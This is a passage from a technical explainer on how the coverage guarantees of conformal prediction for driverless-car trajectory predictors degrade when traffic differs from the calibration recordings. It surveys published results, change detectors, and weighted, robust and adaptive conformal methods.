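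The Waymo and Argoverse clips have an advantage over drone footage here, because cars that record their surroundings also capture how people react to them. But those people were reacting to the software that was driving at the time. If the next version brakes later or leaves smaller gaps, the drivers around it will respond to that instead, and the old recordings will again come from a different source than the traffic that version meets.

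## How much coverage is lost when traffic differs from the sample?

When traffic differs from the recordings, the bounds no longer limit the miss rate, so the loss of coverage has to be measured. In published tests with a 90% coverage target, coverage on different data ranged from 40% to 99.8%. The loss depends on what has changed, and some changes cannot be noticed until the predictor starts to miss.

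### Three ways in which traffic can differ

Traffic can contain the same scenarios as the sample but in different proportions, which can change the miss rate even if people drive the same way. Suppose a predictor misses 0.02% of the time near cars and 0.2% of the time near lorries. Its overall miss rate is 0.025% with the share of lorries in NGSIM (3%) and 0.061% with the share in highD (23%).

Drivers can also behave differently in the same scenario. In one city they may cut into a gap that drivers elsewhere would not enter. The network makes the same predictions from the same inputs, but more of them are wrong.

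A car can also meet a scenario unlike anything recorded, such as a horse on the carriageway or a power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025. No recorded case shows whether the network's output is correct in such a scenario.

Engineers can detect a change of mix without waiting for outcomes by training a classifier to distinguish current inputs from recorded ones. If it beats chance on held-out cases, the mix has changed. The same method can reveal a new kind of scenario if the inputs describe what is new about it. The motorway network's 21 inputs have no entry for an animal, so a horse would appear as a short, slow vehicle or not at all. Engineers need outcomes to detect a change of behaviour, because it does not show in the inputs.

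The distinction also depends on the network's inputs. Engineers who record the weather can treat a wet month as a change of mix, but the motorway network has no input for rain. For its predictions, a wet month is a change of behaviour, because the same 21 input values now lead to different movements.

### Errors on new datasets and in new cities

Most studies of changes in traffic measure how far predictions are from the true path, not how often a prediction set contains it. In the broadest comparison, *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) converted nuScenes (from Boston and Singapore), Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to a common format. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on all three.

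Each network takes in two seconds of movement and predicts six possible paths for the next six seconds. Its error is the distance in metres between the true end point and the nearest predicted one, plus a penalty of at most 1 if the network gave that path a low probability. The table shows the errors of MTR, a network with 60.1 million weights, followed in brackets by those of AutoBot, which has 1.5 million.

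| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.86 (3.36) | 4.50 (4.48) | 7.38 (6.89) |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.72 (4.35) | 2.08 (2.51) | 4.68 (4.43) |
| Waymo | 3.10 (3.73) | 3.63 (3.23) | 2.13 (2.47) |
| All three | 2.27 (3.07) | 1.99 (2.54) | 2.13 (2.47) |

On every dataset, networks trained on that dataset did better than networks trained on another. Each comparison tests both networks on the same cases, so differences in difficulty between datasets cannot explain the gap. For MTR, the increase in error ranged from 8% when it was trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes to almost 250% when it was trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo.

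The larger network did not close this gap. MTR beat AutoBot on all three datasets when both were trained on data from the same source as the test data. But when the sources differed, AutoBot had lower error than both MTR and a third network of 16.5 million weights in four of the six combinations. Rock and colleagues found something similar at German intersections, where the settings that worked best at familiar sites were the worst at a new one.

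More data helped more than a larger network. Training AutoBot on 1.8 million Waymo cases instead of 30,000 reduced its error on Argoverse 2 from 4.04 to 3.23, still above the 2.51 of an AutoBot trained on Argoverse 2. Even when Feng and colleagues used 30,000 training cases from each dataset, training on Waymo gave the lowest average error across the three, which they attribute to the Waymo data's greater variety of manoeuvres.

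Training MTR on all three datasets reduced its nuScenes error from 2.86 to 2.27. The gain was large for rare manoeuvres such as U-turns to the right, where the error fell from 8.13 to 2.98. In the hardest cases, where extrapolating the vehicle's motion misses the true end point by 50 to 100 metres, the error fell only from 4.25 to 4.20. All the test data came from the same three sources as the training data, so these results do not show how well the combined network would do on a fourth.

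Datasets differ in equipment and labelling as well as traffic, so Feng and colleagues also compared cities within one dataset, nuPlan, training AutoBot on 10,000 cases from each city. The network trained in Pittsburgh had an error of 2.4 there, 2.7 in Boston and 3.5 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. The network trained in Boston had an error of 2.2 there but 4.1 in Pittsburgh, so transfer between two cities can work better in one direction than the other.

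Researchers can also create changes that no dataset contains. In an earlier study, from 2022, Bahari and other colleagues altered the road layouts in recorded scenes and found that leading predictors then forecast paths that left the road.

### Average error can hide the danger

Average error can stay almost the same while predictions become more dangerous. In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes by how close the road users came to a conflict, or would have come if one of them had not reacted. They trained and validated networks on the lowest-scoring 80% of scenes and tested them on the other 20%.

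MTR's average error was 0.72 metres in the validation scenes and 0.74 in the riskier ones. But the average number of collisions between a predicted path and the recorded paths of other road users rose from 0.044 to 0.100. Part of this increase arose because the recorded paths themselves overlapped more often in the riskier scenes (0.017 times instead of 0.005). After subtracting these overlaps, the rate still roughly doubled, from 0.039 to 0.083. When the scenes were split at random instead, the rate hardly changed.

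Stoler and colleagues then trained MTR to give more weight to risky scenes and to avoid predicting collisions. This lowered the collision rate in the riskier scenes from 0.100 to 0.086, but raised the average error there from 0.74 to 0.89 metres. A team that chose its predictor by average error would have rejected the change.

### Coverage when calibration and test data differ

A few studies have measured coverage directly. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a test on nuScenes with a simple predictor that assumes each vehicle keeps its current velocity. Conformal prediction, calibrated on 1,000 cases of vehicles driving straight, put a circle around each predicted position. The circles were meant to contain 90% of vehicles but contained only 66.9% of those that were turning, so the miss rate was more than three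 times as high as intended.

Moving from Boston to Singapore, by contrast, barely changed the constant-velocity predictor's errors. AutoBot's error in Singapore was more than 50% higher after training in Boston than after training in Singapore. An obvious explanation is that the constant-velocity predictor has learned nothing about Boston, so it has no Boston-specific patterns to carry over. A predictor that learns more from its training data can be more accurate where it was trained but lose more accuracy elsewhere.

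A change in traffic can also raise coverage. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated on nuScenes vehicles moving at less than 5 m/s (18 km/h). Coverage was 89.7% for slow vehicles and 99.8% for faster ones, whose paths were easier to predict. The paper concludes that coverage never falls short when speed changes, but it tested only the change from slow to fast vehicles. Calibrating on fast vehicles for 90% coverage would give a smaller threshold, because the original one covers 99.8% of them. That smaller threshold could not cover more than 89.7% of slow vehicles and would almost certainly cover fewer.

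The same paper reports an average coverage of 90.9% in pedestrian scenes that were absent from training. However, the researchers calibrated on half of each new scene and tested on the other half, so the result shows that fresh calibration data can restore coverage for a network trained elsewhere. It does not show that an old calibration still holds when the scene changes. The paper also states that the conformal guarantee requires exchangeability but not identical distributions, which is incorrect because exchangeable cases always have identical distributions.

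The largest shortfall is in *CUQDS*, by Huang, He and Miao (2024). They calibrated on part of the official training data of Argoverse 1, an older collection from Miami and Pittsburgh, and tested on 39,472 sequences from its official validation data. Split conformal prediction gave LaneGCN, an existing prediction network, 40.2% coverage, lower than the 49.7% it had without any calibration. Updating the threshold after each test case raised LaneGCN's coverage to 74.6% and that of three other networks to between 71.6% and 83.2%, all below the 90% target.

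Different traffic alone probably did not cause the loss of 50 percentage points. Huang and colleagues assume that the test data come from a changing source, but they do not measure the change. They also do not report coverage on fresh cases from the calibration source, where split conformal prediction should reach 90%. A shortfall there would be due to the procedure. For example, if the network had already trained on the calibration cases, its errors on them would be misleadingly small.

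| Work | Calibration data | Test data | Target coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* | driving straight on | turning | 90% | 66.9% |
| *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* | below 5 m/s | 5 m/s or more | 90% | 99.8% |
| Same work | half of a new pedestrian scene | other half of that scene | 90% | 90.9% |
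| Huang and colleagues, fixed threshold | Argoverse 1, training data | Argoverse 1, validation data | 90% | 40.2% |
| Same work, updated threshold | Argoverse 1, training data | Argoverse 1, validation data | 90% | 74.6% |

The consequences for a planner have so far been easier to study in simulation. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle planning its path among moving agents whose behaviour changed with a measurable quantity, such as traffic density. A planner with ordinary conformal regions, calibrated before the change, had more safety violations than one that adjusted its regions to the current conditions. But simulated agents may not change their behaviour as real drivers do, and the car must be able to observe the quantity to make the adjustment.

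### Strict targets can suffer more

All the tests in the table used a target of 90%, which allows a miss rate of 10%, 200 times the motorway predictor's bound of 0.05%. A change that triples a miss rate of 10% can multiply a rate of 0.05% by much more than three.

Suppose the prediction errors in the two directions, along the road and across it, are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The probability that the true position lies more than a distance t from the predicted one is then $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. If a change multiplies all errors by k while the threshold stays the same, the miss rate rises from ε to

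$$\varepsilon^{1/k^2}.$$

For turning vehicles, the miss rate rose from 10% to 33.1%, which corresponds to a 44% increase in the size of the errors. If the target miss rate were 0.05%, the same increase would raise the actual rate to 2.6%, or 52 times the target.

The increase is smaller if very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. If the probability of an error above t falls as a power of t, all miss rates rise by the same factor, and 0.05% becomes 0.17%. So the measured loss at 90% is compatible with anything from a threefold to a fiftyfold increase at the stricter target. To find out which is closer, researchers would need enough cases from the changed traffic to measure a very low miss rate.

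### Can a car notice the change in time?

A car could switch to more cautious driving if it noticed that its predictions had become unreliable. One way is to watch the prediction errors. The classic method, called *CUSUM*, keeps a running score. If f is the distribution of errors in familiar traffic and g the distribution after a change, each new error $e_t$ updates the score to

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right).$$

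In familiar traffic the logarithm is negative on average, so the score stays near zero. After the traffic changes, it is positive on average, and the score climbs until it passes a threshold and sets off an alarm. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones.

Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that prediction errors switch between a low and a high level even in familiar traffic. The number of road users, their speeds and the look of the scene did not reliably indicate these switches. A detector that uses a single normal error level can therefore flag an ordinary busy junction as a change of source. Their version of CUSUM estimates the current level and adjusts the threshold to it.

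The detector took 8.2 time steps to raise the alarm when it was given the distribution of errors after the change, and 12.4 when it was not. In both cases, the false-alarm rate was about 0.035 per step, or one false alarm every 29 steps on average. At ten steps a second, that is about one every three seconds. In a separate simulation, the average time between false alarms was about 2,200 steps, just under four minutes, with a delay of 11.2 steps.

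*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes a newer detector that works without information about what errors look like after a change. It compares pairs of consecutive errors with pairs seen in familiar traffic, so it also reacts to changes in how often the error level switches. Guo and Su proved that the average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while their upper limit on the detection delay grows only linearly. In principle, making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only a fixed amount of delay.

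They tested the detector on NGSIM, nuScenes and ApolloScape, which was collected in dense Beijing traffic. The table shows the share of familiar cases that set off an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the changed cases.

| Recordings | Newer detector | Guo and Su's 2025 detector |
|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (motorway) | 24% | 36% |
| nuScenes (city) | 31% | 43% |
| ApolloScape (dense city) | 39% | 51% |

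The newer detector is better but still far from practical at this setting. If 1% of motorway driving were unfamiliar, only about one in 26 of its alarms would be genuine.

The algorithm took about 17.5 steps to detect a change in simulated error sequences, or 1.75 seconds at ten steps a second. The printed version checks for a change only once every 50 steps, so this figure presumably comes from a version that checks continuously. The error of a three-second prediction is not fully known until three seconds later, so the total delay could be almost five seconds, during which a car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 145 metres.

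Both detectors were tested on artificial changes. Guo and Su shifted the positions of recorded vehicles by about half a metre on average, in ways chosen to mislead the predictor, and this increased its errors by 148%. They argue that such small shifts resemble the effects of snow or a failing sensor and are harder to detect than larger ones. But real snow might change behaviour gradually rather than suddenly, as in these tests. An unfamiliar scenario that lasts only two seconds, such as a single unexpected swerve, would end before the alarm.

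Detecting the change by counting misses instead of measuring errors would be slower still. For a good detector, the delay in predictions is roughly ln γ divided by K, where γ is the average number of predictions between false alarms and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcome distributions after and before the change. If the miss rate rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, K is about 0.007 per prediction. With one false alarm per million predictions, detection takes about 2,000 predictions. A car that makes 7,200 predictions an hour would take about 16 minutes to detect the change and would have about ten misses in that time.

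A fleet could pool its cars' results and notice much sooner than a single car could that drivers in a city had changed their habits. That would protect later journeys, but not those of the first cars to encounter the change.

### Failures in public traffic

A driverless car can fail in public traffic even when its predictor works correctly. A car that stops at a dark traffic light and waits for remote staff may have predicted every other vehicle correctly, in which case the failure is operational. A car that drives past a stopped school bus has more likely failed to recognise the bus or obey the rule against passing it, since it is easy to predict that a stopped bus will stay still.

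It can be equally hard to tell whether a crash involved a miss. In the fatal Waymo crash of September 2025, the car might have marked the motorcyclist's path as possible and still had no room to get out of the way. To find out, investigators would need the car's log of the movements it marked as possible a few seconds before the crash.

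## Which guarantees survive a change of distribution?

Measured losses of coverage apply only to the changes that researchers tested. A guarantee about other changes requires a limit on how far the new traffic can differ from the recorded traffic, or outcomes collected from the new traffic. Each known method replaces the assumption that the source is unchanged with another assumption.

### Limiting the distance between old and new traffic

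The *total variation distance* between two sources is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under each. A miss is one such event, so if the distance is at most τ, then

$$p_{\text{new}}\le p_{\text{old}}+\tau.$$

With a miss rate of 0.05% in the old traffic and τ = 1%, the limit for the new traffic is 1.05%, 21 times the old rate. The true rate can be that high, because 1% of the new traffic may consist of scenarios that never occurred before, and the predictor may miss in all of them.

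A *density ratio* is the number of times as common a case is in the new traffic as in the old. If it is at most C for every case, then every event is at most C times as probable as before, and

$$p_{\text{new}}\le C\,p_{\text{old}}.$$

With C = 3, a miss rate of 0.05% becomes at most 0.15%. The same argument gives the earlier limit of ε/P(G) on the miss rate in a group G, because each of the group's cases is 1/P(G) times as common for a car that encounters only that group.

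The two limits can differ greatly for the same change. In the earlier example, a rise in the share of lorries from 3% to 23% raised the miss rate from 0.025% to 0.061%. The density ratio is at most 7.7, which limits the new miss rate to 0.19%, whereas the total variation distance is 20 percentage points, which limits it only to 20.03%.

The density ratio is therefore much more useful for a strict target, but it is infinite if the new traffic contains cases that had probability zero in the old. Engineers can combine the two. If such cases make up at most a share τ of the new traffic and the ratio is at most C in the rest, the miss rate is at most $C\,p_{\text{old}}+\tau$.

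The original sample cannot be used to estimate τ or C, because both depend on traffic that it does not contain. A classifier trained to tell old scenarios from new ones can give a lower bound on τ, the distance between the two distributions of scenarios, but not an upper bound. With equal numbers of old and new scenarios, the best possible accuracy is (1 + τ)/2, so an accuracy of 55% on fresh cases indicates a distance of about 10% or more. An accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might exist.

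### Why new scenarios without outcomes are not enough

The best-known theorem on this problem is in *A theory of learning from different domains*, which Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. It concerns classifiers that give one answer per scenario, for example whether a neighbour will cut in. For a classifier h from a class H, with error rates $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$,

$$e_{\text{new}}(h)\le e_{\text{old}}(h)+\tfrac12 d_H+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in H}\big[e_{\text{old}}(h')+e_{\text{new}}(h')\big].$$

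The first term is the error rate in the old traffic, which a hold-out test can bound. The second, $\tfrac12 d_H$, measures how much the scenarios have changed. Two classifiers in H may disagree more often in one kind of traffic than in the other, and $\tfrac12 d_H$ is the largest such difference over all pairs. It is never larger than the total variation distance, because it ignores changes that don't affect how often any pair disagrees. The third term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H has on both kinds of traffic.

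To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest combined error. Whenever h is wrong in the new traffic, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. They disagree at most $\tfrac12 d_H$ more often in the new traffic than in the old. In the old traffic, they disagree only when one of them is wrong, which happens at most $e_{\text{old}}(h)+e_{\text{old}}(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

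Engineers can in principle estimate $d_H$ from scenarios alone, although for a class as rich as the motorway network the allowance for sampling error would exceed 100%. They cannot estimate λ that way, because it includes an error rate in the new traffic. Another city could have exactly the same scenarios as at home, but with drivers who always do the opposite, cutting in when drivers at home would wait and waiting when they would cut in. A classifier that is perfect at home would always be wrong there. The first two terms would be zero, so λ would have to be 100%, even though positions and speeds would look identical in the two cities. With outcomes from the new city, engineers could estimate λ, but they could also run an ordinary hold-out test there and would not need the theorem.

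In *Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation*, published the same year, Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál asked whether weaker conditions would suffice. They considered three assumptions: drivers behave the same way in the same scenario, $d_H$ is small, and λ is small. They proved that dropping either the second or the third leaves no guarantee of success for any method that lacks outcomes from the new source.

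An artificial example shows why unchanged behaviour is a weak assumption. Suppose the recordings give gaps between vehicles in whole centimetres, with only even numbers in the old traffic and only odd numbers in the new. No reasonable network would react to the difference, so $d_H$ is close to zero. No scenario occurs in both, so the assumption of unchanged behaviour is true whatever drivers do at the odd numbers, even if they do the opposite of what they did at the even ones.

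Unlike a classifier, a predictor that outputs sets can always include the true class by marking every class as possible. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, therefore ask how much larger the sets must become under distribution shift. They want coverage for each class separately, which on the motorway means for each type of movement.

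Their argument also compares two possible new sources. Suppose the network gives cut-ins a high output when the gap is large and a low output when it is small. Drivers in one city cut in only when the gap is large, while drivers in another also cut in when it is small. Both cities have the same scenarios in the same proportions, so engineers who record only scenarios get the same data from both. To cover cut-ins in both cities, they must mark cut-ins as possible at small gaps, which makes the sets larger than necessary in the first city. Neither recording more scenarios nor using a randomised method avoids this.

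The alternative is to collect outcomes in the new traffic and set the thresholds again. With K classes, a target miss rate ε and failure probability δ, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least

$$m=\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

cases per class before it can rule anything out. For 17 movements, ε = 0.05% and δ = 0.01, this is about 16,300 cases per movement, or 276,000 in total if all movements are equally common. A change of traffic thus requires about as many new cases as a first calibration. Getting close to the smallest valid sets takes more. If coverage in each class may exceed its target by at most η, the total grows like $K\eta^{-2}\ln K$, and Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of cases per class in advance can improve on this rate.

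They also measured coverage after real changes in images and in recordings of human actions, with a target of 90%. Each cell below gives the coverage with one threshold for all classes, then with a separate threshold for each class. All thresholds came from the old data.

| Change | Overall coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art to photographs, 65 classes | 98.1% / 97.4% | 19.2% / 86.4% | 1.6 / 3.3 |
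| Sketches to photographs, 345 classes | 97.2% / 94.5% | 45.6% / 61.7% | 4.9 / 13.9 |
| Human actions, different dataset and sensor, 5 classes | 50.1% / 49.4% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.7 / 0.8 |

Separate thresholds fixed the problem for the worst class in the first row, helped it in the second but with a serious drawback, and did nothing for it in the third. Han and colleagues note that the old thresholds cannot be used to predict which of these will happen.

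Traffic recordings already contain the outcomes, so collecting them takes fairly little work. But the result must be available before the car relies on its predictor in the new traffic, and new recordings are needed after every relevant change.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

Old outcomes are enough for a guarantee if only the mix of scenarios changes. In 2019, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues published *weighted conformal prediction*, which weights the calibration cases to resemble the new mix. Each case's weight, w(x), is the density of its scenario in the new mix divided by its density in the old one. As in Lee, Barber and Willett's method for groups of cases, the threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches a share 1 − ε of the total, which includes the new case's weight.

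Suppose a neighbour has already begun to cut in in 1% of the recorded scenarios, but in 5% of those on a new motorway. Scenarios with a cut-in then get a weight of 5, and the others get 95/99, or about 0.96. Suppose also that the target miss rate is 1% and that, in 10,000 calibration cases, the predictor at the old threshold misses in 20 of the 100 cut-in scenarios and 80 of the other 9,900, which meets the target exactly. The weighted misses total 20 × 5 + 80 × 0.96 ≈ 177, so the miss rate on the new motorway would be 1.77%. The method therefore loosens the threshold until the weighted miss rate is back at 1%.

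This makes the sets larger and the calibration less precise. By the usual formula for weighted samples, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, the 10,000 weighted cases give about as much precision as 8,600 unweighted ones. If a scenario becomes frequent enough, the method also has to mark every movement as possible in it. With 63,786 calibration cases and a target of 0.05%, this happens when the scenario's weight exceeds about 32, because it then carries more than 0.05% of the total weight by itself.

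Moderate errors in the weights do little harm. If the true share of cut-in scenarios is 5% and the engineers estimate 4%, no scenario is more than 1.25 times as common as they assumed, so the limit rises from 0.05% to 0.063%. But with 21 continuous features, they would have to estimate the ratio at every combination of values, and the estimate could be wrong by a large factor where few scenarios were recorded. Gibbs and Candès (2021) write in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that the method requires the ratio to be known or very accurately estimated.

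Weighting fails if behaviour changes within a scenario. Suppose 1% of drivers used to cut in without any visible preparation and now 5% do. The scenarios look the same, so every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't change. If the predictor rules out a fifth of these cut-ins, the miss rate they cause rises from 0.2% to 1%.

Predictors with a separate threshold for each movement keep their coverage when only the frequency of the movements changes. If cut-ins become more frequent but the scenarios that precede them look the same as before, the scores of cut-ins have the same distribution, so the old threshold still covers the same share of them. Han and colleagues confirmed this in a controlled test. Chen and colleagues' conformal thresholds are set separately for each movement, so they would keep their coverage under such a change. This reasoning does not apply to a city where drivers cut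 into smaller gaps, because the scenarios before a cut-in look different there.

Weighting also fails for scenarios without a counterpart in the sample, because their density ratio is infinite. A correct calculation would therefore mark every movement as possible. In practice, engineers estimate the ratio with a trained classifier. The estimate is normally finite, so the car would use an ordinary threshold that no recorded case supports. A horse, for example, would get the weight of a short, slow vehicle.

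### Giving more weight to recent traffic

When engineers cannot say how traffic is changing, they may still believe that last week's traffic resembles today's more than last year's does. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound for weights that rest on such a belief. Let Z be the sequence of n calibration cases followed by the new case, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. For any weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance, the loss of coverage is at most

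$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,d_{TV}(Z,Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i},$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them changes nothing and the loss is zero, so the weights do no harm when traffic has not changed. If the cases are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the source of case i and today's source. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests higher weights for more recent data, since old cases then contribute little to the loss.

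In an experiment on Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while that of Barber and colleagues' weighted intervals stayed close to it. The weighted method tolerates less change in the distribution when the target error rate is stricter. If each new case comes from a source at a distance η from the previous one, and the weights shrink by a constant factor with age, the loss of coverage is at most about 2η times the effective number of past cases the method uses. At a target error rate of 0.05%, that number must be at least 2,000 for the method to rule anything out. Keeping the loss below 0.05 percentage points therefore requires η to be below 0.000000125, or a total change of less than 0.8 percentage points over 63,786 cases. Traffic that goes from flowing to jammed in 45 minutes probably changes much more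 than that.

Barber and colleagues also prove a stronger version that replaces the distance between the cases with the distance between their scores. A change in something the network doesn't use, such as the colour of the cars, then doesn't weaken the guarantee. But engineers need outcomes from the new traffic to measure how the scores have changed.

### Preparing for every source within a given distance

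*Robust conformal prediction* needs no information about the direction of the change. Engineers choose a measure of distance and a radius, then enlarge the prediction sets until the coverage guarantee holds for every distribution within that radius of the original. Cauchois and colleagues developed the method for a family of distances called f-divergences.

How strictly the engineers have to calibrate depends heavily on the choice of distance. For a target miss rate of ε and a total variation radius of τ, they have to calibrate at ε − τ, which is impossible if τ is ε or more. With a target of 0.05% and a radius of 0.1%, for example, the predictor has to mark everything as possible. If the density ratio is at most C, they calibrate at ε/C, which takes about C times as many cases.

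The Kullback–Leibler divergence is one of the f-divergences. A radius of 0.01 allows for little more than a rise in the share of lorries from 3% to 5.7%. If the target miss rate is 10%, the engineers can cover every source within this radius by calibrating at 6.3%. If the target is 0.05%, they have to calibrate at 4 × 10⁻¹³, which takes more than two trillion cases. This many are needed because the radius also includes sources in which only misses become a billion times as common. Raising the miss rate from 4 × 10⁻¹³ to 0.05% changes so little of the traffic that the divergence is only 0.01.

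Strict targets are easier to meet if the change moves every score only a little. Suppose each prediction error in the new traffic is at most r metres larger than a corresponding error in the old. If a circle of radius C contained the vehicle with probability 1 − ε in the old traffic, a circle of radius C + r does so in the new, for any ε. With C = 2 metres and r = 0.5 metres, the circle's area grows by 56%.

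Rahaman and colleagues use this kind of enlargement in their planner and try to keep r small. The planner relies on a measurable cause of the change, such as traffic density. They use recordings made under varied conditions to train a diffusion model, a network that produces artificial data by removing random noise step by step. While driving, the car measures the current conditions, and the model generates prediction errors to match. The planner takes its threshold C from these artificial errors, then adds a margin for the remaining difference r between artificial and real errors.

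The guarantee holds if r is at least as large as the true difference and the planner finds a permissible path at every time step. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know r without prior information. They estimate it from a few real cases under the current conditions, or derive a limit from how well the model reproduces such cases. If they have no such cases, they use cases from the most similar conditions on record. That may work for a density between two recorded ones, but not for a snowstorm when the model's data cover only rain.

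They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents, whose goals shifted sideways in ten steps. The diffusion model learned from only five of the ten resulting environments. Artificial data without the extra margin still led to safety violations when the vehicle planned its whole path at the start. With the margin, coverage reached the 90% target in all ten environments, and there were almost no violations. However, each unfamiliar environment was next to at least one that the model had learned from. The calculation took up to half a second per time step, which may be too slow for a simulation with steps of an eighth of a second.

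A stricter target would expose a further weakness. Even a miss rate of 0.05% yields a finite threshold, because the engineers can use the model to generate as many artificial errors as they like. But the model has learned about rare errors only from the recordings. If those contain no unannounced swerves, a million artificial cases are unlikely to include any realistic ones, and the guarantee then depends entirely on the margin r.

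### Correcting the threshold after each miss

Gibbs and Candès' method, *adaptive conformal inference*, requires no assumption about how the traffic changes. The car keeps a working miss rate $\varepsilon_t$ and uses it to set the threshold for prediction t. Once it has seen what the driver did, it updates

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+\gamma\,(\varepsilon-m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a fixed step size. A miss lowers the working rate by almost γ, so the next sets are larger. Each correct prediction raises it by γε, so the sets slowly shrink again.

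If the working rate drops below zero, the method marks everything as possible, and the next prediction cannot miss. If it rises above one, the method marks nothing as possible, and the next prediction has to miss. The working rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up T updates gives $\varepsilon_{T+1}=\varepsilon_1+\gamma(T\varepsilon-\text{number of misses})$, and it follows that

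$$\left|\frac{\text{number of misses}}{T}-\varepsilon\right|\le\frac{\max(\varepsilon_1,\,1-\varepsilon_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With a step of 0.01 and 10,000 predictions, the miss rate over the whole period is within about one percentage point of the target, however the traffic changes. This is useful when the target is 10%, but with a target of 0.05% the actual rate can be as high as 1.06%. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 percentage points takes about 200,000 predictions, or 28 hours for a car that makes 7,200 an hour.

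The bound applies to an average over time, so it guarantees nothing about the next prediction. A method that ignores the traffic also has a long-run miss rate of 0.05% if it repeatedly marks everything as possible 1,999 times and then nothing as possible once. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee weaker than those that assume a limited change in distribution.

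With a strict target, a single miss can make adaptive conformal inference useless to the planner for several minutes. If the working rate starts at 0.05% and the step is 0.01, one miss lowers the rate to −0.95%, and the car has to treat every movement as possible until the rate is back to zero. Each later prediction raises the rate by only 0.0005 percentage points, so this takes about 1,900 predictions, or 16 minutes. A step of 0.0001 avoids this after a single miss, but the car then needs about 20 million predictions to bring the margin down to 0.05 percentage points.

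The correction also comes only after a driver has done something the predictor ruled out. If that miss causes a crash, the larger sets help only on later journeys. The update rule also requires the car to observe each outcome before it makes the next prediction, which does not happen when it predicts three seconds ahead.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices, with a target of 90% and a step of 0.005. Coverage, averaged over two years at a time, stayed close to the target even for the mortgage lender Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed threshold failed. With this step, the theorem guarantees that average coverage over 39,472 predictions is within half a percentage point of the target. Huang and colleagues updated the threshold after each of 39,472 vehicle predictions, but coverage with LaneGCN was only 74.6%. The theorem does not apply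 to their rule, which adjusts the threshold directly instead of the working miss rate.

### When the car's own plan changes the traffic

Drivers and pedestrians react to an automated car, so new driving software changes the traffic around it. Unlike with a change in the weather, engineers know when this change will happen and can allow for it beforehand. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car approaching a pedestrian.

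The car first follows a cautious plan many times, keeping a radius r clear around the pedestrian's predicted path. From the recorded paths, the engineers compute the radius q that would have been enough. They want to use a smaller radius and a more direct plan, but the pedestrian may react differently to it. So they add an allowance to q equal to the change in the plan multiplied by a constant β, which is an upper limit on how far the pedestrian's path can shift when the car's controls change by one unit.

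This is circular, because the new radius determines the new plan and the new plan determines the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues resolve it with a second constant, which limits how much the plan changes when the radius changes. If κ is the product of the two constants, the new radius r′ is safe if

$$r'\ge q+\kappa\,|r'-r|.$$

When q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). With r = 2 metres, q = 0.8 metres and κ = 0.5, the new radius is 1.2 metres. This shrinks the radius by 0.8 metres, so the pedestrian may stray up to 0.4 metres further in response, and adding that to q gives 1.2 metres. The engineers then record the reaction to the new plan and repeat the calculation. If q is larger than r and κ is 1 or more, no radius is large enough, because every enlargement could provoke a reaction at least as large.

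In a simulation with 1,000 runs per plan and a coverage target of 90%, this method kept its coverage while the radius shrank. When the planner recalibrated after each change but left out the allowance, coverage fell to almost zero in the first few rounds, then recovered once the plan stopped changing. In a second simulation with small drones, the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre within five rounds. None of the compared methods caused collisions there, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute to the other drones having learned to avoid them.

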